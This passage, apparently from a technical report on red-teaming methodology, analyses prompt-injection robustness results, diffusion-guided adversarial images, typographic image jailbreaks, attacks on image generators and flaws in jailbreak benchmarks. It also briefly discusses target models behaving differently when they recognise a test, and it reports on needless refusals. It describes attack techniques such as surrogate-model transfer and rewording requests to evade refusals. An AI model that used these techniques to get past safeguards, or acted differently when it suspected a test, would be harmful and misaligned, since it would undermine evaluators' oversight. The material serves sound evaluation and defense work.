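OpenAI trained GPT-5.6 on attacks from GPT-Red, and had trained earlier models on attacks from GPT-Red's weaker predecessors. It ranked a set of GPT-Red's attacks by how often they worked, trained GPT-5.6 on the less successful half and kept the rest for testing. It also held back all of agentic coding and one dataset from each broad type of task.

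The results depend heavily on the test. OpenAI reports some as robustness, the share of attacks that the model resists, but they appear here as success rates for the attacker:

| Attacks on GPT-5.6 | Successful (% of attempts) |
|---|---|
| Direct injections by GPT-Red | 0.05 |
| Direct injections that imitate the target's reasoning | 4.1 |
| GPT-Red's attacks in the copy of the contest | Under 4 |
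| Hardest held-out attacks, datasets and task types | 11 to 50 |
| Human attacks from the contest, rerun | 0, after correction of one grading error |

About one direct injection in 2,000 (0.05%) succeeded against GPT-5.6. This is impressive, but GPT-5.6 had trained on GPT-Red's attacks, so the result is weaker evidence of how well it would resist an unfamiliar attacker. The improvement was also large for attacks that imitate the target's reasoning, which had succeeded against GPT-5.1 about 95% of the time.

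The figure of under 4% in the copied contest isn't directly comparable with the 84%, because it is a share of attempts and the 84% is a share of scenarios. If each attempt had a 4% chance and the attempts were independent, an attacker with 20 tries would succeed at least once 56% of the time. But OpenAI ran the test without the filters and other safeguards its products have, so a real attacker would probably do worse.

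The hardest held-out tests best show what remains to be fixed. GPT-5.6 resisted between 50% and 89% of the attacks in these tests, depending on the test. Some failures may be grading errors, since OpenAI warns that noisy labels and ambiguous tasks prevent any model from scoring 100% on some tests. The tests also deliberately use strong attacks, so the success rate doesn't estimate how often an ordinary attack would work. But an attacker needs only one attack that works, and OpenAI accepts that robustness is far from solved.

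The perfect score on human attacks has the usual weakness of a result from a stored set, because the people who wrote the attacks had no chance to adapt them to GPT-5.6.

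## Generating images as test inputs

Attacker models mostly write text, but testers also use generative models to test systems that work with images. This involves three separate tasks:

- To test an image classifier, which assigns a picture to a category, they generate pictures that it might put in the wrong category.
- To test a model that reads both images and text, they generate a picture to accompany a request.
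- To test an image generator, they have a language model write prompts that might make it produce a prohibited picture.

Each task needs a different kind of judge. A classifier fails when its answer is wrong, so the tester must know what the picture shows. An image-reading model fails when it complies with a request it should refuse, and a judge can usually tell from its written reply. For an image generator, the judge must examine the picture it produces.

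### Rendering a picture and steering it

Most recent methods use a diffusion model, the type of generator behind Stable Diffusion and DALL-E 3. It works like this:

1. During training, a program adds random noise to real pictures in small steps until only noise is left.
2. The model learns to predict the noise in a picture at any step.
3. To make a new picture, the model starts from pure noise and removes a little of it at a time.
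4. A text prompt, such as "a backpack in a wheat field", influences each prediction, so the noise gradually turns into a picture that matches the prompt.

A tester can use a diffusion model simply to render a scene from a prompt, and the target receives the image only when it is finished. If the target gives the right answer, the tester can try another prompt or another random starting point.

Steering brings in the target while the picture is still forming. At each step, a program works out which small changes would make the target more likely to give a wrong answer, and adds them to the changes the generator would have made anyway:

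change to x = ∇ log p(x) + w · ∇ log p(y | x)

Here x is the unfinished picture, y is the wrong answer the tester wants, and ∇ denotes the gradient, the direction in which a quantity rises fastest. The first term moves x towards pictures the generator is likely to produce, and the second raises the probability that the target answers y. The tester chooses the weight w. Researchers call these gradients "scores", but they are unrelated to the scores a judge gives.

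In *Efficient Generation of Targeted and Transferable Adversarial Examples for Vision-Language Models*, Guo, Pang and colleagues (2024) derive their version of the formula from Bayes' theorem. The probability of a picture x given the answer y is proportional to p(x) · p(y | x), and taking logarithms turns this product into a sum.

Suppose the generator alone would darken one patch of the picture by 2 units, while the target's gradient, before it is multiplied by the weight w, would lighten it by 5. With w = 0.2, the change is −2 + 0.2 × 5 = −1, so the patch still gets darker. With w = 1, it gets lighter by 3. A higher weight makes the target more likely to fail, but it can also distort the picture until it no longer shows the intended object.

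Steering requires the target's gradients, which outsiders can't get for a commercial model. Guo and colleagues instead used several versions of CLIP, an open model that matches pictures with text, as stand-ins. Some of the resulting pictures also worked against commercial models, including GPT-4V.

Developers can use the same calculation as a safeguard, to steer the generator away from unwanted results. According to OpenAI's *DALL·E 3 System Card* (2023), when a classifier detected a sexually suggestive image, the system ran the request again and used the classifier to guide the generator away from such content.

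### Six roles for a diffusion model

Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *Adversarial Diffusion Across Modalities*, surveyed attacks that involve diffusion models and sorted them by what the diffusion model does:

| Role | How it works | Main targets |
|---|---|---|
| Trained generator | The tester trains the diffusion model to produce attacks. | Text models |
| Latent perturbation | The tester converts an existing picture into the generator's internal representation, alters it using gradients and converts it back. | Image classifiers |
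| Guidance | The tester adds a gradient at each step, as in the formula above. | Image classifiers and some image-reading models |
| Off-the-shelf inference | A diffusion model of text, with no attack training, fills in a prompt that could lead to a chosen reply. | Text models |
| Renderer | The diffusion model makes a picture, and no gradient passes through it. | Image-reading models |
| Victim | The diffusion model is itself the target. | Image generators and diffusion models of text |

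Latent perturbation usually starts from a photograph and keeps much of its content, whereas guidance can create a new scene from noise. The most important difference for a tester is whether the method uses gradients. A renderer needs no access to the target's weights, but it can't adjust the picture during generation.

In tests of image-reading models, rendering is much more common than steering a diffusion model. Of the ten papers on these models in the survey, Alotaibi and Ahmed count only two that use steering.

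### Testing image classifiers

An adversarial example used to mean a photograph with changes too small to alter what it shows. An altered photograph of a 7 still showed a 7, so nobody had to check the label again.

In *Constructing Unrestricted Adversarial Examples with Generative Models*, Song, Kushman and colleagues (2018) removed the need to start from an existing photograph. They define an unrestricted adversarial example as any realistic image that a classifier would label differently than people would. This definition covers many more possible failures, but the tester can no longer take the correct label from an existing photograph.

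Their method came before the widespread use of diffusion. It uses a generative adversarial network (GAN), which turns a list of random numbers and a chosen label into a picture. The team searched for numbers that met three conditions:

- The target gives the wrong label.
- The numbers stay close to a random starting point, so that the search doesn't keep producing the same picture.
- A separate classifier still recognises the intended label.

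The last condition makes the picture more likely to show the right object but doesn't guarantee it. As *AT-GAN* (2019) points out, a classifier can recognise a picture that looks unrealistic to people, so Song and colleagues' method still needs human checks.

The team made 1,000 pictures of each handwritten digit for each of two classifiers with certified defences, which carry a mathematical guarantee against small changes to an image. Every picture already fooled its classifier, so without a human check the success rate would have been 100%. Five workers then labelled each picture as one of the ten digits or none of them. The majority vote matched the intended digit for 86.6% of one classifier's pictures and 88.8% of the other's.

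The remaining 11% to 13% were label errors or unusable pictures, not failures by the classifier. For the digit 1, people confirmed only 48.3% and 57.3% of the pictures, far below the averages. The workers were reliable, since their majority votes were correct for 99.6% of ordinary digit images.

For the stronger defence, changes within the guaranteed limit could cause errors on at most 5.8% of images. The 88.8% success rate doesn't break that guarantee, because Song and colleagues generated new images instead of slightly changing existing ones. But it does show that the guarantee is little help in predicting how the defence will handle other kinds of input.

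Generated images can have few label errors. *Fine-grained Synthesis of Unrestricted Adversarial Examples* (2019) used a newer GAN to make pictures of scenes and objects, and the majority vote of three workers matched the label for 99.2% of them. The rate was 99.7% when the method changed only fine details and 98.7% when it made broader changes of style. The images and tasks differed from those of Song and colleagues, so the improvement may not come from the method alone.

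#### ImageNet-D

In *ImageNet-D*, Zhang, Pan and colleagues (2024) used a diffusion model, Stable Diffusion, only to render images. They combined 113 kinds of object with 468 backgrounds, 47 textures and 32 materials to make pictures such as a backpack in a wheat field or a backpack made of leather, and took each picture's label from its prompt.

The unusual scenes were surprisingly easy to classify. One version of CLIP identified about 94% to 96% of the objects in them, compared with 75% in the ordinary photographs of ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled images. The team made the test harder by keeping only pictures that four models had all misclassified, then had people remove bad ones, which left 4,835.

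| Model | Correct on ImageNet (%) | Correct on ImageNet-D (%) |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet101, a conventional classifier | 67.7 | 12.6 |
| CLIP ViT-B/16 | 68.0 | 21.9 |
| LLaVA, which reads images and text | 79.3 | 49.7 |
| LLaVA-1.5 | 89.1 | 72.0 |

None of the models in the table was used to select the pictures, so the difficulty carried over to new models. But the LLaVA models had an easier task, because they only had to choose between the correct category and the wrong one that CLIP favoured most. The original LLaVA scored 49.7%, no better than the 50% expected from random guessing.

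How the images were selected seems to matter more here than whether a diffusion model generated them. When the team filtered real ImageNet photographs in a similar way, CLIP ViT-B/16 identified only 11.1% of them, half its score on the generated images. The generator's advantage was that it could easily supply many scenes, including ones that would be hard to photograph.

Graduate students first checked the selected pictures. The team then showed a sample to online workers and asked whether they could recognise the named object and whether the thing shown could be used as that object. Ten workers judged each picture. Each batch of up to 20 pictures also contained an obvious example of the object, a picture of something else, and two pictures that appeared twice. The team discarded the answers of anyone who got the obvious cases wrong or contradicted themselves. The 679 remaining workers reached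 91.09% agreement.

This check was more careful than a simple vote but more lenient than Song and colleagues', because people see a ladle more easily when told to look for one, and an object can work as a ladle without looking much like one. Asking workers to choose from a list of objects would be a stricter test, but a list of 113 would be impractical. A tester could instead offer the intended label and a few plausible alternatives, including the target model's answer.

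### How much label errors can explain

Suppose a tester generates 1,000 pictures and 10% no longer show the stated object. The classifier's answer differs from the stated label on 300 pictures, which gives an apparent failure rate of 30%. At worst, those 300 include all 100 mislabelled pictures. Label errors then account for a third of the apparent failures, and the classifier fails on 200 of the 900 correctly labelled pictures, or 22%.

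The same calculation works for any apparent failure rate a and share of wrong labels e, provided that a is at least e. Label errors can explain at most e/a of the apparent failures, and the failure rate on correctly labelled pictures is at least (a − e)/(1 − e). With 10% of labels wrong:

| Apparent failure rate | Largest share that label errors can explain | Lowest possible failure rate on correctly labelled pictures |
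|---|---|---|
| 12% | 83% | 2% |
| 30% | 33% | 22% |
| 90% | 11% | 89% |

A 10% label error rate could therefore account for most of a good classifier's failures, but it makes little difference when the failure rate is very high. Label errors can also hide failures. If the generator draws a spoon when asked for a ladle and the classifier answers "ladle", the tester counts the answer as correct. In the 30% example, if the classifier agreed with all 100 wrong labels, its failure rate on the other pictures would be 300 out of 900, or 33%.

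Selecting hard pictures increases the share with wrong labels. If the classifier fails on 5% of the 900 correctly labelled pictures, which is 45, and disagrees with all 100 wrong labels, a tester who keeps only the apparent failures will have 145 pictures, 69% of them mislabelled. People therefore need to check the labels after selection, because the error rate can be much higher among the selected pictures than in the original pool.

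Zhang, Pan and colleagues did check the labels after selecting the images. If the 91.09% agreement means that about 9% of the final labels are wrong, ResNet101's failure rate falls from 87% to no less than 86%. Up to a third of LLaVA-1.5's apparent failures could be label errors, so its failure rate could fall much more. The low scores of the older classifiers are therefore stronger evidence than the smaller drops for newer models.

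### Testing models that read images

A model that can read images may refuse a request written in text but comply when part of the request is in a picture. A picture can also carry a prompt injection. Image injections were a smaller part of GPT-Red's training than text injections.

Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2023) built *MM-SafetyBench*, a test of the first weakness, in four steps. The steps are easier to follow with a harmless example, such as a cooking assistant whose developer has told it not to give cake recipes.

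1. GPT-4 wrote questions for 13 scenarios that developers' usage policies restrict, ranging from fraud to financial advice. The team removed repeated questions and those that GPT-4 itself answered precisely, leaving 1,680. In the harmless case, a question might ask how to bake a lemon cake.
2. GPT-4 picked out the key phrase in each question, here "lemon cake".
3. The team made three images for each phrase: a picture from Stable Diffusion, the phrase in black type on a white background, and a combination with the picture above the typed phrase.
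4. They reworded the question so that it referred to the image instead of containing the phrase, for example by asking how to bake the item shown.

This produced 5,040 image-question pairs. The table gives the ASR, as a percentage of questions, for the 7-billion-parameter version of LLaVA-1.5. The second row averages only the eight scenarios about plainly harmful requests.

| Scenarios | Text only | Generated picture | Typed phrase | Picture and typed phrase |
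|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 13 | 41.0 | 45.4 | 71.5 | 72.1 |
| Eight plainly harmful | 11.4 | 16.1 | 55.2 | 55.6 |

The text-only rate is high across all 13 scenarios partly because of what the team counted as unsafe. In the other five scenarios, the model could fail by expressing a political opinion or by giving legal, financial or health advice without a disclaimer. Without any image, it did so in most cases.

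In both rows, the typed phrase accounts for nearly all the increase. The generated picture alone raised the rate by less than five points, and adding it to the typed phrase made almost no difference. With the larger 13-billion-parameter version of LLaVA-1.5, the picture alone raised the average by 0.6 points. Testers could have found most of this weakness without a generative model, using a program that renders text as an image.

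The effect of the picture is hard to isolate because the wording changed too. If the target mistakes the lemon cake for a cheesecake, it may answer the wrong question, and the judge will count the attack as failed. Comparing against text-only questions also doesn't separate the effect of adding an image from the effect of what the image shows.

A smaller experiment by Liu and colleagues helps with the second problem. They paired 300 harmful questions with either a relevant picture from a web search or an unrelated one. With unrelated pictures, LLaVA-1.5 answered about 5.1% of questions on illegal activity and 2.3% of those on hate speech, close to the 7-billion-parameter model's text-only rates of 5.3% and 3.8%. Relevant pictures raised the rates considerably. The picture's content therefore seems to matter, although these were ordinary web images rather than generated ones.

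To measure the effect of a generated picture, a tester should send the same wording as text alone, with a blank image, with an unrelated generated picture and with a relevant one. A separate comparison could replace the key phrase in the text with an image that depicts it or shows it as typed words. Before counting a failed attack as good behaviour, the tester should also check that the target can identify the object or read the words. Some models in the 2023 experiments appeared safe because they misread the image or only described it. Liu and colleagues therefore reported how often each model refused, as well as the attack success rate (ASR).

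LLaVA-1.5 is now an old model, and newer attacks do more than illustrate a key phrase. In IDEATOR, a 2025 method that Alotaibi and Ahmed describe, an image-reading model proposes attacks and a diffusion model renders the pictures. IDEATOR succeeded 94% of the time against MiniGPT-4, an early open model, 46% against GPT-4o and 20% against Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The method as a whole could therefore still work on commercial models, but these rates don't measure how much the pictures added to the text.

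In *MME-Safety*, Shi, Lyu and colleagues (2026) take a step towards separating the effects of text and image. Their benchmark, which they used to test 17 models, labels how well each conceals the risk. A tester could use these labels to see whether a target model fails mainly when the harmful part is in the image.

Methods are also hard to compare because papers use different tests. Alotaibi and Ahmed, whose search ended in May 2026, found no benchmark built specifically for adversarial inputs generated by diffusion models. That finding depends on what counts as such a benchmark, since ImageNet-D consists entirely of diffusion-generated pictures and MM-SafetyBench contains many. Neither, however, compares different ways of using a diffusion model. A benchmark that did would need to give each method the same goals, target access and number of queries, and check the labels the same way.

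### Testing image generators

An attacker model can write prompts for an image generator much as it does for a chatbot. *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses on Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes two aims. One is to make the generator draw something other than what the prompt describes, and adding just five random characters to the prompt can do this. The other is to get past safeguards and obtain a prohibited picture. Some prohibited pictures are illegal to create even for a test, which limits what a tester can try.

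OpenAI's tests of DALL-E 3 show that prompts written by a model can give different results from prompts written by real users. To check whether the system would draw public figures, OpenAI had GPT-4 write 500 prompts asking for them. A classifier looked for faces in the resulting pictures, a version of GPT-4 that reads images identified them, and people reviewed the labelled faces. An early version of DALL-E 3 produced public figures in 2.5% of the pictures. The launch version, which had stronger safeguards, produced none.

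OpenAI then tested the launch version on 500 prompts from early users that had seemed likely to produce public figures. About 0.7% still did. The system refused 62.8%, either in ChatGPT or in the image generator, and the rest produced pictures without public figures. These prompts were less explicit than GPT-4's. The early version had sometimes drawn a recognisable person in response to a general description, a weakness that a test using only direct requests would have missed.

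The difference is small, at three or four cases in 500. OpenAI had chosen the users' prompts because they were risky, so the 0.7% is not the failure rate in ordinary use. But these failures show that the problem wasn't solved, despite the score of zero on the generated prompts. An attacker model could cover more of these cases by writing indirect descriptions as well as names.

OpenAI also found that a prompt's label can be wrong for the picture it produces. When building the classifier for sexually suggestive images, the company first labelled each picture according to whether its prompt seemed unsafe. Some unsafe prompts produced harmless pictures, which made the training data unreliable. After the team used another image classifier to help correct the labels, the original classifier's AUC on pictures from early users rose from 73.9% to 81.1%. AUC is the chance that the classifier ranks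 a random unsuitable picture above a random acceptable one. A tester who counts every picture from a harmful prompt as a success would also mislabel the harmless ones.

For GPT-4o's image generation, OpenAI used automatically generated conversations and measured needless refusals as well as unsafe results. The figures in OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT‑4o System Card* (2025) show the cost of an extra safeguard:

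| Safeguards | Unsafe results (%) | Needless refusals (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Filters on prompts and pictures | 3.1 | 10.1 |
| The same filters, plus refusals by the chat model | 2.5 | 17.0 |

The chat model's refusals reduced unsafe results by 0.6 percentage points but increased needless refusals by 6.9 points, which the ASR doesn't measure. OpenAI found similar performance on prompts from human red teamers, which suggests that the generated conversations weren't unusually easy.

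A more recent test shows why it also helps to report what happens before a picture reaches the user. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* (2026) reports an automated evaluation that used prompts designed to produce prohibited pictures. OpenAI doesn't say whether a model wrote the prompts. The main version of the new generator showed an unsafe picture for 1.09% of prompts, compared with 1.64% for the previous release. The difference wasn't statistically significant, so the test doesn't establish that the new system is safer.

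The overall rate also does not reflect large differences between categories in how the system avoided showing unsafe pictures. For prompts about hate, it made a safe picture 87.7% of the time and blocked 11.9%. For sexual content, it did so only 10.4% of the time and blocked 89.1%. In both categories, well under 1% of prompts produced an unsafe picture that the user could see, but safety for sexual content depended much more on blocking. If a developer offered the same generator without those filters, the 1.09% would be a poor guide to the risk.

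## Checking that generated inputs test what they claim to test

Text prompts can be mislabeled, just as generated pictures can. A model asked for 500 requests that the target should refuse will probably write some that the target should answer, some that nobody could answer, and many that repeat one another. All of these affect the attack success rate (ASR) unless someone finds them before the test.

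A tester can audit a set in six steps:

1. Write down what the target should refuse, with the policy or rule behind each category.
2. Draw a random sample from every category. Have at least two people independently label each prompt as a clear violation, borderline, acceptable or unanswerable.
3. Group the prompts that ask for the same thing or use the same trick.
4. Count the valid groups in each category, and write more where there are too few.
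5. Compare the prompts with ones that real users or attackers have written.
6. Send the base prompts to the target unchanged, and read every one that it answers.

People can often label every prompt in a public set, since these sets typically contain only 100 to 500 harmful prompts (Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues, 2025, *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness*). Larger sets, with many thousands of prompts, need to be sampled. If the labellers reject 10 of 100 randomly chosen prompts, the share of bad prompts in the whole set is probably between 5% and 18%. If they reject none, it could still be as high as 3%.

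### Prompts that the target should answer

Chouldechova and colleagues audited 160 supposedly harmful prompts that Chu, Liu and colleagues had used in *Comprehensive Assessment of Jailbreak Attacks Against LLMs*, a 2024 comparison of jailbreak methods. The set has ten prompts for each of 16 uses that AI providers' policies restrict. Chu, Liu and colleagues had reported that even without an attack, the attack success rate (ASR) was 31% for Llama 2 7B and 52% for Vicuna 7B. In some categories, such as adult content, it reached 80% to 94%.

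Much of this is due to the prompts. One adult-content prompt asks for tips on using adult dating apps, and another asks how paid subscriptions on adult websites work. Chouldechova and colleagues argue that answering them would not violate any reasonable reading of the policies.

They then compared the ten prompts about political activities with the OpenAI policy that was probably in force at the time. It prohibited political campaigning and lobbying, including campaign materials aimed at particular demographic groups. Complying with one prompt would clearly have violated the policy. Seven other prompts were borderline, and two were acceptable. Most of the ten ask whether the model can do something, without naming a candidate or an audience, so a model can say yes or ask for more details without producing any campaign material. In the sample replies that Chu and colleagues provided, Llama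 3 refused only the clear violation.

The audit gives individual verdicts only for these ten prompts, so it doesn't establish how many of the 160 are acceptable. A high rate without an attack could also mean that the model is unsafe, but results from a different set of prompts make that unlikely for Llama 2 7B. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, sent the model 50 plain requests from AdvBench, and the ASR was 0% with all three judges. For Vicuna 7B, the ASR was 4%, 24% or 30%, depending on the judge, so weak safety training probably explains part of its 52%.

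Acceptable prompts can distort a comparison. Suppose a tutoring assistant should explain methods but withhold homework answers. A tester has 100 prompts meant to request those answers, but 30 only ask for an explanation. The assistant rightly gives the explanations, and the judge counts all 30 as successes.

| Attack | Successes on the 70 valid prompts | Reported ASR (% of all 100 prompts) |
|---|---|---|
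| None | 0 (0%) | 30 |
| A | 7 (10%) | 37 |
| B | 14 (20%) | 44 |

Attack B works twice as often as attack A, but its reported attack success rate is only about a fifth higher. The assistant also appears to fail 30% of the time when nobody is attacking it.

Unanswerable prompts can lower the ASR instead. In *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024) found a generated prompt that asks whether the user has cancer "based on these symptoms" but lists no symptoms. People also write unanswerable prompts, and one set that Souly and colleagues examined includes a request for classified information about nuclear weapons. A strict judge will score such a prompt as a failure however good the attack is, while a judge that looks only for refusals may score an invented answer as a success. Bad prompts that raise the ASR and bad prompts that lower it can partly cancel out, so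 a plausible ASR isn't evidence that the set is sound.

For their own benchmark, StrongREJECT, Souly and colleagues selected 313 prompts in six categories that all the major providers they checked prohibit. They kept only distinct prompts that the latest models refused and that a moderately capable model could answer. A person with internet access also had to be able to write an answer within an hour, which makes the replies easier to check. According to *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* (2026), the newer benchmark GuidedBench likewise includes only answerable prompts that current models refuse.

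Keeping only the prompts that a model refuses removes many acceptable prompts, but it also removes harmful requests that current models already answer, which are the failures a developer most needs to know about. It is safer to have a person check the label of any prompt that a model answers. If the request is harmful, it should stay in the set, and the tester should report the attack success rate (ASR) both with and without an attack.

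### Repeated requests in AdvBench

AdvBench, which supplied the goals for several experiments on PAIR, TAP and Crescendo, shows how a generated set can become repetitive. Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023) created it for *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, the paper that introduced GCG. They wrote 50 harmful requests themselves, then repeatedly showed five of these, chosen at random, to a version of Vicuna without refusal training and asked it for ten more.

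The final set has 520 requests. At ten new requests per call, that would take about 52 calls, so each of the 50 examples would appear in about five of them. A model given the same example five times, with no record of its earlier answers, is likely to repeat some ideas. The appendix that describes the process mentions no check for duplicates.

Lermen, Rogers-Smith and Ladish (2023), in *LoRA Fine-tuning Efficiently Undoes Safety Training in Llama 2-Chat 70B*, found that 24 of the 520 requests in AdvBench contain the word "bomb", 19 contain "insider trading" and 17 contain "government database". If no request contains two of these terms, the three topics make up about 12% of the set. Yet AdvBench has no requests focused on some much larger risks, such as biological weapons.

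Lermen and colleagues made a replacement set of 783 requests, only 7 of which contain the word "bomb". However, GPT-4 wrote ten requests from each handwritten example, so the set may contain many small groups of similar requests that counting a single word wouldn't reveal.

Golchin and Wetter (2026), in *Intent Laundering*, scored the similarity of every pair of requests in AdvBench. At a threshold of 0.95, more than 45% of the requests nearly matched at least one other. At 0.85, about 11% were unique, compared with nearly 94% of an equally large sample from GSM8K, a collection of school maths problems. In HarmBench, 16% of the requests had a near match at 0.85.

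These figures depend heavily on the threshold. The comparison with GSM8K also makes AdvBench look worse than it should, because maths problems contain different names, objects and numbers, while requests for harmful tutorials share many phrases even when they ask for different things. The repeated bomb requests show that AdvBench does contain real duplicates, but the 11% figure probably overstates how many.

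Researchers still use AdvBench widely. Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026), in *What Counts as Attack Success?*, reviewed 76 red teaming papers from a June 2025 search and found that AdvBench was the dataset those papers reused most often. They then used all 520 of its requests in their own experiment. Nguyen and colleagues used the 50-request subset that Chao and colleagues had chosen to avoid duplicates. The subset removes much of the repetition, but 50 requests are few enough to leave a wide margin of error.

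Running a second benchmark may help less than expected because benchmarks can share prompts. About 10% of StrongREJECT's prompts come from AdvBench, and Beyer and colleagues note that JailbreakBench also overlaps with AdvBench. Other datasets contain duplicates within themselves. A practitioner interviewed for *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (2026) described most of the sentences in BeaverTails, another safety dataset, as rewordings of the same harmful actions.

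### Measuring variety

Only 11 of the 76 papers in Wan and colleagues' review measured how varied the attacks were. The two main ways to measure variety are word overlap and embedding distance.

Word overlap measures how many words two prompts share. One version, Jaccard similarity, is the number of distinct words that appear in both prompts divided by the number that appear in either. It is 0 if the prompts share no words and 1 if they use the same words.

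Embedding distance compares the meanings of two prompts. A language model turns each prompt into a list of numbers, called an embedding, which can be treated as an arrow in a space with many dimensions. The distance is 1 minus the cosine of the angle between the two arrows. Prompts with similar meanings should have arrows that point in nearly the same direction, so the distance between them should be close to 0.

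Consider three plain requests to the assistant with the dummy password:

- "Tell me the stored password."
- "What secret phrase were you given?"
- "Tell me the stored recipe."

The first two requests ask for the same thing but share no words, so their Jaccard similarity is 0. The first and third ask for different things but share four of their six distinct words, so their similarity is 0.67. A tester who relied on word overlap would keep both versions of the password request and might discard the recipe. Embeddings should do better on these examples.

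Measures of how much the wording or embeddings vary can still miss repetition of an idea. Suppose the attacker writes 100 messages from a technician, an auditor, a new manager and so on. The wording varies, and the embeddings may be far apart because the stories differ. Yet all 100 messages test whether the assistant trusts an unverified claim of authority, and a developer could defeat them all by fixing that one weakness. To notice this, someone has to label each message's trick as well as its goal, as Samvelyan and colleagues did with the grid in Rainbow Teaming.

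Automatic filters also miss unsuitable inputs that people then have to remove. *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), a benchmark of undesirable chatbot behaviour, used a program to drop any real user query whose embedding had a cosine similarity of at least 0.85 to that of a query already kept, which left 368 queries. Reviewers then removed another 46, some because they were near-duplicates the program had missed and others because they weren't in English.

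Coverage requires a separate count. Wei, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Learning-Based Automated Adversarial Red-Teaming for Robustness Evaluation of Large Language Models*, define it as the share of threat categories in which at least one prompt exposes a weakness:

coverage = (number of categories with a score above the threshold) / (number of categories)

A set with 95 successful prompts in one of six categories and one in each of the other five still has 100% coverage. Coverage also depends on the target model, so the same set would have low coverage against a very secure one. For an audit before the test, counting the valid, distinct prompts in each category, whether or not they succeed, is more informative.

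### How duplicates change an average

Suppose a set of 20 prompts contains ten versions of the routine-check attack and ten other distinct attacks, so it tests 11 ideas. Assistant A fails all ten routine-check prompts and resists the other ten. Assistant B resists the routine-check prompts but fails five of the others.

| Assistant | ASR (% of 20 prompts) | ASR (% of 11 ideas) |
|---|---|---|
| A | 50 | 9 |
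| B | 25 | 45 |

A looks twice as vulnerable as B if we count prompts, while B looks about five times as vulnerable as A if we count ideas. The prompt-based ASR might be the right one if half of all real attackers used routine checks, but a tester should choose such weights deliberately rather than let them depend on which idea the attacker model happened to repeat.

The versions can still be useful because a model may refuse one wording and answer another. Golchin and Wetter, however, argue that one reply is enough to test a model on each harmful intent. A tester who keeps the versions can calculate the success rate within each group and then average the groups. If assistant A failed only six of its ten routine checks, that idea would count as 0.6 of a success.

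Duplicates also make a result look more certain than it is. *FUSE* (2026), a framework for testing dangerous capabilities, found 38 redundant questions in a set of 200, leaving 162 distinct ones. It concludes that treating all 200 as independent makes the margin of error too narrow by a factor of √(200/162), or 1.11.

That correction is too small if the copies always succeed or fail together. The largest group has 12 near-identical questions, so a single weakness can change 12 of the 200 results. A standard adjustment divides the square of the total number of questions by the sum of the squared group sizes. The 200 questions form 152 groups of one and ten larger groups, which gives 200² / 486, or about 82 independent questions. The margin would then be too narrow by a factor of 1.56. In practice the copies won't always agree, so the right factor is probably lower.

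*FUSE* also argues that duplicates don't change the expected average. This holds if repeated questions are on average as hard as the others, but any particular set can still be badly skewed, as with the two assistants.

### Comparing generated prompts with real ones

A valid and varied set of test inputs can still be unlike anything the target model will receive in use. Golchin and Wetter found that AdvBench and HarmBench rely on openly incriminating phrases such as "without getting caught". They argue that even unskilled attackers seldom state their intentions this openly.

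Golchin and Wetter's evidence about the wording is a count of common phrases, which shows that the datasets are blunt but does not show how real attackers write. To test whether the bluntness matters, they used a language model to reword the requests without such phrases. The average attack success rate (ASR) across ten models rose from about 4% to 88% for AdvBench and from about 11% to 79% for HarmBench. A low ASR on the original requests may therefore show mainly that a model recognises alarming words. Rewording can also make a request less harmful, so people need to label the new versions before anyone treats the whole increase as a safety failure. Golchin and Wetter work at Labelbox, a data-labelling company, which has an interest in showing that existing datasets are poor.

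Beyer and colleagues also point out that prompts in the usual datasets are mostly short, in English and limited to one message, whereas users write in many languages and hold long conversations. They suggest looking for real harmful requests in collections such as WildChat, which contains a million logged conversations with ChatGPT. *EUDAIMONIA* took its user queries from WildChat. In *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice*, practitioners who built datasets from people's conversations with models thought the range of participants and tasks had made the datasets more diverse.

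Real logs have gaps too. They come from the users of one product, few of whom may be skilled attackers. They also record what people tried against an older model, which may differ from what they would try now.

A tester can check realism by mixing, say, 100 real attempts with 100 generated ones that have the same goals, then asking people to sort them. If the sorters are right about half the time, they can't tell the two apart. The tester should then run both sets on the target, because prompts that look alike to people may still have different success rates. OpenAI's tests of DALL-E 3 came close to this second comparison, but the users' prompts were less direct than the generated ones, so any difference in success rates could come from who wrote the prompts or from how direct they were.

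### When the target recognises the test

Unrealistic prompts can also lead the target to recognize that it is being tested, and it may then behave differently. An assistant might guard a dummy password more carefully because the conversation resembles a security exam, which would make the ASR too low. It might also reveal the password because a string like "test1234" obviously protects nothing, which would make the ASR too high.

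If the target's written reasoning is available, a tester can count how often it mentions that the input might be a test. A mention shows only that the target considered this possibility, not that it concluded it was being tested or acted on the suspicion.

To check whether artificial details affect the ASR, the tester can write two versions of the same scenario, one with placeholder names and an obviously fake password and one with realistic details, and assign each attack to a version at random. If the assistant reveals the password in 5% of attempts with the fake details and 15% with the realistic ones, the artificial details make the test understate the risk. If the rates are equal, those details probably don't matter, but the target could still be recognising the test from something that both versions share. This experiment is more reliable than comparing the ASR in conversations that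 mention a test with the ASR in the rest, because a clumsy prompt may both arouse suspicion and fail for other reasons.

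## Accounting for the model the inputs were selected against

Valid, varied and realistic prompts can still give an unfair comparison between models. Testers often generate a large pool of prompts and keep the ones that make a model fail. If they use only one model to select the prompts, that model is later tested entirely on prompts it has already failed.

Suppose an attacker writes 1,000 prompts for two assistants, A and B. Each assistant fails on 100 of them, and 40 of those prompts defeat both. The assistants are equally robust, but the attack success rate (ASR) depends on which prompts the tester keeps:

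| Prompts in the set | Number of prompts | ASR for A (% of prompts) | ASR for B (% of prompts) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The whole pool | 1,000 | 10 | 10 |
| A's failures | 100 | 100 | 40 |
| B's failures | 100 | 40 | 100 |
| Prompts that defeated either | 160 | 62.5 | 62.5 |

The combined set treats A and B equally, although it makes both look about six times as vulnerable as they did on the whole pool. It doesn't give a fair comparison with a third assistant, C. If C also fails on 100 of the 1,000 prompts, but only 60 of those are in the combined set, its ASR is 37.5%. C looks much safer than A and B only because the tester discarded its other 40 failures.

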